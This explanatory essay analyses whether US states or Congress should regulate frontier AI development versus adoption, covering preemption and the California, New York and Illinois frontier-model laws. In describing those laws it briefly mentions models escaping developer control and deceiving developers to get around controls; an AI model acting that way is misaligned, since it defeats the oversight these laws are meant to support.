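# Should US states regulate the development of frontier AI or only its adoption?

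## What would it mean to split AI regulation between Congress and the states?

In the United States, Congress and the fifty state legislatures can all pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and so far the states have done most of the legislating. California, New York and Illinois each have a law aimed at companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described those laws in July 2026, when Congress was still working from drafts. Legislators usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

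Some lawyers, investors and members of Congress want Congress to oversee development, meaning the research, training, testing and safety work that produces a model. The states would govern adoption, which covers whether, where and how quickly people, firms and public bodies start using AI, and under what rules they use it. Supporters' main argument is that one state's rule on development changes the model that people in the other forty-nine states get, while a rule on use mostly affects people in the state that passed it.

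### From training data to a hospital ward

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, describes six stages that a model goes through. The same model could end up in both a radiology department and a high school.

The developer begins by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from across the internet. It can filter out duplicates, private or copyrighted material, and examples that contain dangerous knowledge. A legislature could require the developer to disclose where the data came from. The developer then pre-trains the model, which learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Lawmakers could require the developer to notify an agency of a large training run, or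 to guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) against theft.

Post-training makes the resulting model useful. Engineers train the model further on chosen examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Lawmakers can set many safety requirements at this stage, including which dangers the developer must test for, who checks the results, and what result should hold back a release.

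The developer then builds a product around the model, with an interface, web access and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is the system built around the model GPT-5. Deployment comes next, when the developer, or another company building on the model, makes it available to users. The developer may sell access over the internet or publish the weights for anyone to download. Some companies also use systems internally, where outsiders know little about them.

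Say a medical software firm buys access to a frontier model, trains it further on radiological images, and licenses the product to a hospital in Ohio. A nearby school district signs up for a tutoring version. Ohio could require a radiologist to sign off on every reading, or require the hospital to tell patients that software was used. It could also ban the tutor from classrooms below a certain grade. None of these rules would require the original developer to change the model. But the developer also monitors the model for problems and updates it, often by fine-tuning it again, so some training happens while the hospital is using the product.

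The proposal would divide authority at deployment. One example is the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026. Bullock quotes its definition of development, which covers a developer's acts on a model "prior to its deployment": setting training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Safety testing before release would therefore be a federal matter. States would keep their laws on the "distribution, offering, or use" of AI products, in the wording that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes. The medical firm's extra training is hard to classify because it is training but happens after the original developer has released the model.

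### Police power, commerce and preemption

State legislatures have a general authority, which lawyers call the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. States use it to license doctors and set speed limits. Congress has no equivalent and may act only under powers that the Constitution grants. The Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people, according to National Geographic's *Roles of State and Federal Governments*.

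Congress's most important power over AI is its power to regulate commerce among the states, which is very broad. In the Darby case of 1941, quoted in Justia's *Federal Police Power*, a unanimous Supreme Court called this power "complete in itself" and dismissed the Tenth Amendment as "but a truism". A hospital's purchase of diagnostic software is commerce too. Congress could very probably regulate most commercial uses of AI as well as its development, so leaving adoption to the states would be a choice that Congress could later reverse.

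When Congress legislates, federal law can displace state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail. This is called preemption. Congress may state it explicitly in a statute, or courts may infer it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides inferred preemption into two types. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state rules. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

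How much power the states lose depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law nonprofit, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, because states may set stricter pollution standards than the federal one but not weaker ones. A ceiling is a federal standard that states may not exceed. Suppose Congress required frontier developers to publish a safety plan. Illinois could still require the outside audits in its own law if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

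Where Congress has passed nothing, no federal statute preempts state law. David Rubenstein, a constitutional law professor at Washburn University, concludes in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025) that the states have the legal and political remit to regulate AI until Congress does. Courts can still strike down some state laws under the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on the states that courts infer from Congress's power over commerce.

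### "Regulate use, not development"

The slogan comes from *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) by Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Perault argues that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it. The law punishes attacking someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Governments likewise held websites and users accountable and did not regulate the protocols underlying email and the web. Perault wants prosecutors to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade against people who misuse AI, with extra technical training if they need it. He argues that rules on building models would most burden start-ups, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, and would not directly protect fraud victims.

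Perault addressed both statehouses and Congress, and gave neither the job of regulating development. Ten days later, in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), he criticised state-by-state regulation and also wanted regulators to stay far away from model development. So the idea began as a view about what government should regulate, and the question of which government should do it came later.

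Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, answered this question before a House Judiciary subcommittee on 18 September 2025. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he cited Perault's post and derived a division of roles from three constitutional principles. First, the federal government alone handles matters on which the country's economic and political stability depends. Frazier counts frontier AI among them, partly because AI has made biological weapons easier to build. Second, a state's authority ends at its border. Third, government needs the consent of the governed, which Texans cannot give or withhold when California in effect legislates for everyone.

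Frazier based his proposed split largely on a technical premise, telling the subcommittee that developers cannot afford "50 different training runs", so any one state's demands on the training process shape the model that the whole country receives. He concluded that developing frontier models is "a national undertaking", while states can properly set "deployment rules tailored to local concerns" for how the models are used within their borders.

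That would leave the states a good deal to do. Frazier would have them police unfair and deceptive practices, set standards for what public agencies buy, require disclosure in particular settings, and expand training and AI literacy. In a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, a later conversation with Perault and the firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, Frazier compared the split to car regulation, where California may set speed limits and license drivers but should not redesign the engine for the whole nation. He thought states should decide questions such as how a doctor uses AI or when a school introduces it to children. He considered the vast majority of the roughly 1,100 AI bills he counted in state legislatures in 2025 to be narrow and local in this way, and the dispute is over the rest. He also granted that fine-tuning and mixing open models "blur that picture" of the split.

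The supporters have different stakes. a16z invests in AI companies that stand to gain from lighter rules on building models, including the kind of start-up whose compliance costs Perault cites. The firm also calls for a consistent national framework in place of a patchwork of state laws. But in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast episode from January 2026, its staff argued that policymakers should focus on harmful uses, and not on how developers build models, until people understand AI's marginal risks better. Frazier holds an academic post and a fellowship at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology. A grant from the Institute for Humane Studies paid for research assistance on the essay version of his testimony, *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*. In *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation With Matt Perault* (2025), the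 host from ITIF, a technology think tank, told Perault that the principle "really resonates" with the organization.

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, praised the Great American AI Act for setting one national standard on how companies develop models while leaving states able to protect children (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). She said she worried that fifty sets of rules would put American companies behind China's. Members of Congress who back the split are also claiming authority for Congress.

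Frazier has not always kept to the line between development and adoption. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, wanted Congress, "not states", to hold primary authority over the "direction, pace, and diffusion" of AI innovation, and diffusion means adoption. He also proposed a federal Office of AI Adoption, modelled on the agency that brought electricity to rural America. Such an office could work alongside state rules for hospitals and schools, but primary federal authority over how fast AI spreads is harder to reconcile with those rules.

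### Other ways to divide the work

The main alternative is the current arrangement, in which states may regulate both development and use until Congress steps in. Rubenstein defends it because Americans are nowhere near agreement on what AI policy should aim for. Until they are, he argues, friction between governments keeps any single institution from controlling the outcome. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, made a historical case for it at the hearing where Frazier testified, crediting the states with the rules on data breaches and website privacy policies that Congress never wrote for the internet (transcript, House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2025). Yet when a member asked where states should lead on AI, Richards, who opposes preemption, singled out "deployment of AI rather than generation of AI", a position quite close to Frazier's.

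Congress could instead take charge of both development and adoption. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked the subcommittee to preempt state rules on frontier models first, and then state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments. States would keep general laws, such as those against fraud. The moratorium that Congress considered in the summer of 2025 would have gone further. Bullock says it would have displaced every AI-specific state law and put essentially nothing in its place.

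Congress and the states could also share oversight of development. Caleb Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which has a stake in the question because it lobbies for safety laws in Congress and in the states. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) urged Congress to pass federal oversight without first settling the fight over preemption, which in practice would create a floor. Knapp considers the feared patchwork of state laws hypothetical, because the leading states are building on one another's laws and setting a de facto national standard. But Frazier objects to California writing a national standard. A floor would not meet that objection, because the strictest state could still add requirements and a developer with a single model would have to follow them everywhere. A ceiling or a plain ban on state rules about development would meet it. Bullock proposes a narrower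 trade, in which federal audits, transparency duties and incident reports replace the matching state requirements and other state AI laws remain in force.

### Law, policy and competence

Supporters of the split often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. One is the legal claim that the Constitution already bars states from regulating frontier development. Frazier argues that the subject belongs "squarely and exclusively" to the national government, and he denies that states may step in when Congress doesn't act. Rubenstein reads the Constitution in nearly the opposite way. If courts agreed with Frazier, a preemption statute would be unnecessary because developers could sue and win.

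The policy claim is that states should leave development alone even where they could lawfully regulate it. Whether that is right depends on what training costs, how much delay a state law causes, and whether the law requires any change to training. If courts uphold state regulation of development, supporters of the claim can still ask Congress to preempt it. Perault's original post makes the policy claim without relying on the Commerce Clause. But one of his arguments also counts against state authority over adoption. In the conversation with Frazier, he worried about a start-up that must offer one tool in California, a different one in New York and another in Florida. Differing state rules on products and their use would create that burden just as surely as differing rules on training.

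Proponents argue least for the claim that states are good at governing adoption. States may be the wrong bodies to regulate training runs and also write poor rules for how radiologists use AI. Frazier himself has limited confidence in state legislators. He described them as drawn to "regulating first and asking questions later", and said he could list some fifty measures that would do more for children's mental health than a ban on AI companions. Such a ban governs who may use a product, which the proposal leaves to the states. A defender can reply that a bad rule on use does damage in only one state, while the others watch and learn. That is a reason to prefer many small mistakes to a single national one, but it doesn't show that states regulate AI in hospitals and schools well.

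## What do state laws on frontier models require?

The strength of Frazier's objection to state demands on training depends on whether California, New York or Illinois has made any. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after she and the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

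These laws mostly require companies to disclose information. One requirement can affect whether a company releases a model, but its terms are written by the company.

### Who has to comply

The three laws define the companies they cover in almost the same words. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner article *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* named Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies the Illinois law covers.

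Large developers have most of the duties. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model but had little revenue would not face them.

The safety duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder,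 assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased hiring software.

### Publishing, reporting and auditing

In each state, a company's main duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels at which a model could become dangerous, the company's safeguards, its use of outside testers, the protection of unreleased weights against theft, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

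A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model, can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions.

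Developers give some information only to the state. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which are narrowly defined. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. An incident that causes no harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

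The main differences between the states are in deadlines, filings and audits.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | State filing from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis |
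| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Company filing with the state | No | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
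| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities, or to a colleague with the power to investigate it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees in other roles must rely on their state's general whistleblower law.

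Only Illinois requires an audit. Each year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor in which it has no financial interest, give that auditor unredacted documents, and publish the report with appropriate redactions. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has substantially complied with the law's publication and risk-management rules, including the duty to follow the developer's own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have auditors assess whether the developer's safeguards are adequate for the catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

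### Does any duty change training or release?

None of the three laws specifies what data a developer may use, how it must train a model, or which test result should stop a release. A separate California law on training data also requires disclosure.

The duty to follow the framework comes closest. Suppose a company's framework promises not to release any model that can give expert help with biological weapons until outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards. The company then finds that its new model can give such help, but releases it before the testing is done to beat a competitor. California's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million, because the state's law requires a company to follow its own framework. The law would make the company's voluntary promise about release enforceable, and it would do the same for a promise about training, such as one to filter dangerous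 material out of the data.

Each company chooses what to promise in its framework. The framework must describe how the company applies safeguards and reviews them when deciding to release a model, so a document with no safeguards would hardly meet the definition, but the legislatures set no level of acceptable risk. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This freedom gives a cautious company some reason to promise less than it intends to do.

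New York and Illinois also attach a condition to development itself. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement. Illinois has almost the same rule. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, and contains nothing about the model, although the rule is worded like a licence to train models. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's new office can write further rules, though those the statute mentions all concern reporting and publication.

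These laws still regulate development, since that term covers a company's safety work. The Office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), described the law as installing guardrails on "the development of frontier artificial intelligence models". But Frazier's warning about developers who cannot afford fifty training runs does not apply to these laws, because a company could meet every duty in all three states with one training run and one model.

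### The stricter rules that failed

The warning applies much better to an earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive fine-tuned versions of them.

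The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to put cybersecurity protections in place, write a safety protocol, and build the ability to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything but training, evaluation and legal compliance.

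The penalties were also larger. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The state could also have asked a court for an injunction. After the veto, a working group convened by Newsom wrote the report that SB 53 draws on. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

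New York made a similar change after its governor had signed the bill. The original version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required appropriate safeguards against such harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought it into line with SB 53 and removed the ban on risky releases.

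The amendments to the New York law broadened the harms it covers but reduced what it requires of companies. The first text covered harms to at least 100 people, while the final one covers harms to more than 50. The legislature also dropped a test that would often have excused developers when someone else used the model to do harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the test required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

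Some advocates of regulation regard this as a serious loss. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the first RAISE text because its ban on unreasonably risky releases would give the state recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. Under SB 53, a company can meet its duty to follow its published framework even if that framework is weak.

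Colorado's SB 24-205, from 2024, instead covered "high-risk" AI systems regardless of how much computation went into them. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says the law placed a broad duty of reasonable care on both the companies that build such systems and those that use them, to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in an automated system's results. It also required yearly impact assessments. Of the developer duties that states signed into law, this duty of care and the ban in the first RAISE text had the clearest potential to change a product. For example, a developer that found its hiring tool rejecting older applicants might have had to retrain it.

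Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination never took effect. A federal court order blocked enforcement in April 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools used in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs and education. It eliminates that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Developers keep some transparency and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. CFO Dive reported that employers must tell people they are using such a tool and must describe its role within 30 days if it materially influences a decision against someone.

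In each of these three states, a governor or legislature removed the duty most likely to change the model or product and kept duties to disclose. Illinois has since added the yearly audit, but the audit checks compliance and does not set a safety standard.

### Cost, enforcement and the patchwork complaint

Critics say that state laws on AI are becoming a costly patchwork. Their loudest complaints about cost have been about versions that legislators later weakened. The AI Alliance, an industry group, argued in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that the unamended RAISE bill would create a bureaucracy that distracted companies from real safety work. It also predicted that developers would stop offering advanced models in New York. Technology companies made a similar prediction about Colorado's first law, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Because both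 predictions were about the earlier versions, they are weak evidence of what the narrower laws cost.

The statutes give some idea of what developers will have to pay for. New York and Illinois will each divide the cost of running their programmes among the large developers. Illinois also requires developers to pay for an audit, which may well be their most expensive duty because it recurs every year and gives outsiders access to internal records. But the California Legislature found that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Those companies had therefore done much of the writing and testing before the law passed.

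The fines are small compared with the revenue a company must have before the main duties apply to it. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, and a $3 million penalty is at most 0.6 per cent. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws do not clearly cap the penalties for a single day, so the total could be higher if a state brought claims for many violations at once.

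In early December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws whose main duties already apply, so the record of enforcement will be short. Outsiders will also see little of the incident reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish yearly figures on these incidents, with companies' names removed. New York's first report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. Until then, the public will learn of violations mainly through lawsuits by an attorney general, the companies' own publications and the press.

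Lawyers who advise the companies disagree about whether the state laws are a "patchwork". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues used the word in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), when Pritzker signed SB 315. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had created "essentially a national framework", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that they had used "the same core regulatory template". But Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* called parts of the New York law, including its 72-hour deadline, "a marked departure" from California's.

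None of the three state laws appears to forbid anything that another requires, so a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest version of each duty. It would report incidents to each state within 72 hours, write one detailed framework, publish the machine-readable summaries that Illinois requires, and pay for the audit. California and Illinois also prevent their cities from adding rules on frontier models.

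The remaining burden is duplicated administration. A company that has an incident must notify three sets of officials. Each state will accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents, but not with another state's rule. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires comparable audits. This is a nuisance for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but it is unlikely to slow research much.

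The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is more persuasive as a prediction. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California and added a filing, and Illinois then added audits. If a fourth state brought back the limits on releasing models that California and New York rejected, companies would face more than extra paperwork. Frazier's point about consent also holds regardless of how wealthy the regulated companies are.

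## How can one state's law change AI research and development elsewhere?

None of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois dictates how developers train their models. The argument for keeping states out of development is mostly about what would happen if a state law did. In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, Frazier (2025) points out that developers do not train a separate model for each state, because a single training run can cost billions of dollars and uses data and computers from around the country. If California banned some kind of training data, a developer could stop serving the state, but Frazier presumes that it would comply because it has so many users there. It would then train one model under California's rule and offer the same model in Texas, whose residents had no vote on the rule.

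This reasoning holds only if the rule affects the expensive part of training and the developer would rather obey it everywhere than pay for a second model or leave California.

### What would a second training run cost?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry's spending and computing power, estimates that xAI's model Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. It multiplied 246 million hours of H100 chip time by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The number of hours is uncertain because it depends largely on vague public statements by xAI. In July 2026, Grok 4's training run was still the largest known in Epoch AI's data.

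Estimates of the cost of training newer models vary widely. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, reports costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the 2026 generation and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, puts a frontier training run at about $1.5 billion in 2026.

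The time spent training leading language models has also grown, by about 40% a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that waited could start with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects developers to reach that limit around 2027.

If California banned data that a developer wanted to use everywhere else, the developer could train one model under California's rule or train two, one with the data and one without. If each final training run cost $490 million, as Grok 4's did, training two models would cost $980 million. Fifty runs would cost $24.5 billion. Each run would take about 102 days on 100,000 H100 chips, so the developer could either wait another 102 days for the second model or train both at once on twice as many chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips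 at $3 billion to $5 billion.

Frazier is about right that training two frontier models is "a billion dollar undertaking", but a second run would not double the development cost. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research, and much of that work would serve both versions of a model. If OpenAI had repeated every final run that year, its R&D computing bill would have risen by about 10 per cent. Final runs made up about 12 per cent of R&D computing spending at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax.

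The largest developers could now pay for a second run fairly easily. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate it spends $980 million about every nine days.

A developer wouldn't necessarily choose to train a separate model for California. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a podcast in which Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained that developers want to be sure they have the right methods before they bet on a large run. A model without the banned data might need its own experiments, and would certainly need its own post-training and safety tests. It would also use chips that the developer could otherwise use for its next model. A company would pay for this only if obeying California's rule everywhere would cost it more, for example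 because the data made the model much better at something customers wanted. Otherwise it would train one model, as Frazier expects.

The figure of fifty runs is less realistic. The number of runs depends on how many state rules conflict, and rules can differ without conflicting. If ten states each banned a different kind of training data, one model trained without any of the ten kinds would be legal in all of them. A developer would need fifty runs only if every state required something that the others forbade. But Frazier's argument doesn't depend on the number of runs, because if a developer trains one model to satisfy the strictest states, people in the other states still get a model shaped by the strictest states' laws.

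### Large markets, downstream users and open weights

A state can influence AI companies elsewhere without regulating how they train models. If its market is large enough, a company may follow its rule nationwide because one procedure is simpler than two. Frazier grants that emissions rules have spread this way. In AI, the effect is easiest to see in laws that require developers to publish information. A developer that writes a safety framework for California will presumably use it in New York and Illinois, and anyone in Texas can read it.

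In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) describe several ways one state's law can affect AI development elsewhere. They wrote for a16z in September 2025, before New York's governor had signed or amended the RAISE Act. They argue that a company cannot confine a safety disclosure to one state, because a statement covering only the risks in New York would probably break New York's law. A company in Seattle or Austin would have to describe decisions its staff made there. The version of the RAISE Act they examined also used the cost of training to determine which developers it covered, wherever the training took place. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold would have to change what it did outside New York.

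This route depends on the size of the state, because California can count on companies to stay but Vermont probably cannot. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that an AI developer may be unable to leave even a small state, because other companies build on its model. For example, a developer in Washington State might sell access to its model to a Texas firm, which uses it to offer a legal assistant to customers in New York. The model would then be in use in New York even though the developer has no customers there. The version of RAISE they read covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state".

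California's law reaches the original developer more directly. Its definition of a frontier developer, reproduced by Counsel Stack, contains no condition on where a model is trained. A firm that adapts the model with much less computation does not become a frontier developer, so the duties stay with the company that originally trained it.

In Perault and Ramaswamy's most worrying example, New York could stop a developer in Washington State from publishing a model because someone else's use of it in New York created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature has since removed the ban that example relied on, leaving mainly disclosure requirements.

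A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can forbid its customers to serve New York, block connections from there, and cancel the accounts of customers who ignore the ban. A developer that publishes its model's weights has almost no control over where the model is used, since anyone can copy the weights and run the model on their own computers. Its licence could prohibit use in New York, but Perault and Ramaswamy say that people could get around this so easily that the developer might still be liable. If a state banned the release of certain open-weight models, a developer could be sure of complying only by not publishing them anywhere, so people in other states couldn't download them either.

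Frazier's conclusion therefore holds for open-weight models even if training is cheap. Current laws do not force that choice, because a developer can publish both its weights and its safety framework. But a ban on risky releases that also applied to small developers would affect the start-ups that Perault and Ramaswamy are concerned about.

*Preempting Fragmentation* (2025), an opinion piece in the National Law Review, takes the idea of spillover much further. It argues that AI development needs data, energy and talent to move freely between states, so one state's interference with any of them can alter the whole market. That is true, but a state also affects the energy market when it refuses a permit for a power station. If every such effect counted against a state law, states could regulate very little.

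### What can a developer vary by state?

Frazier calls AI training "not a modular process" and contrasts it with products that a company can make differently for different places. That is a fair description of pre-training, but a developer can vary much of what comes after it from place to place.

The cheapest change a developer can make for users in one state is to add a paragraph to the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. This costs almost nothing. The developer can also put a filter in front of the model to block certain requests, or turn off a feature for people whose internet addresses are in that state. A fine-tuned version costs more, because engineers have to train the model further and test it again.

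| What a state might require | Cheapest way to comply | Likely effect in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Leave certain material out of the pre-training data | Train one model without it | People get the same altered model |
| Refuse certain requests from residents | Use a filter, a system prompt or a fine-tuned version in that state | None, unless the company prefers one version |
| Check users' ages or show them a notice | Change the app or website in that state | None, unless the company prefers one version |
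| Finish a safety test before release | Test the model once | A later release, if the company keeps a single launch date |
| Publish a safety framework | Write one document | People can read it, but the model need not change |

*Memory Scarcity* gives a rough idea of how much cheaper the later stages are. It estimates that a frontier run costs about 40 times as much as bringing an openly available model up to the level of the previous frontier through post-training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. The paper puts the cost of a frontier run at $1.5 billion, so the cheaper route would cost about $37 million. Changing how a finished model answers Californians should cost much less, because the model already has the abilities it needs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also notes that developers can derive smaller models from a large one for a fraction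 of what the large one cost.

Even so, fifty versions at $37 million each would cost nearly $1.9 billion, more than the original run. The developer would also have to retest every version after each update. Post-training may also become more expensive, since Epoch AI expects OpenAI to use more computation in training once it learns to scale that stage productively.

Frazier's proposals leave room for local variation. His draft federal bill would stop states from regulating "AI innovation", which covers designing, training and distributing models. But it excludes "tailoring, fine-tuning, or application of AI systems for specific local purposes" unless this mainly determines what the developer sells across state lines. The draft would also allow state rules on AI use that have only a very small, incidental influence on a model's design.

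For the most serious risks, however, safeguards that apply only within one state would be nearly useless. Suppose California required models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and a developer applied this safeguard only to users in California. Someone in Nevada could still use the model to make a pathogen, which could then spread to Los Angeles. To protect its own residents, California would need the developer to apply the safeguard everywhere. A rule about tutoring software can work nearly as well when it applies only within the state, but for catastrophic risks, the rules that would help residents most also have the largest effects outside the state.

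Releasing weights openly makes it even harder to offer a different version of a model in each state. System prompts and external filters are part of the developer's service, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Only changes to the weights themselves are included in the download, and those changes affect users in every state.

### Have local rules changed models so far?

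Frazier's argument, like that of Perault and Ramaswamy at a16z, rests mainly on what state laws could do. Frazier told the House subcommittee that contradictory laws "may" slow progress by forcing developers to change their training schedules, and Perault and Ramaswamy use a hypothetical developer in Washington State. None of the three names a model that a state law has changed, delayed or kept off the market.

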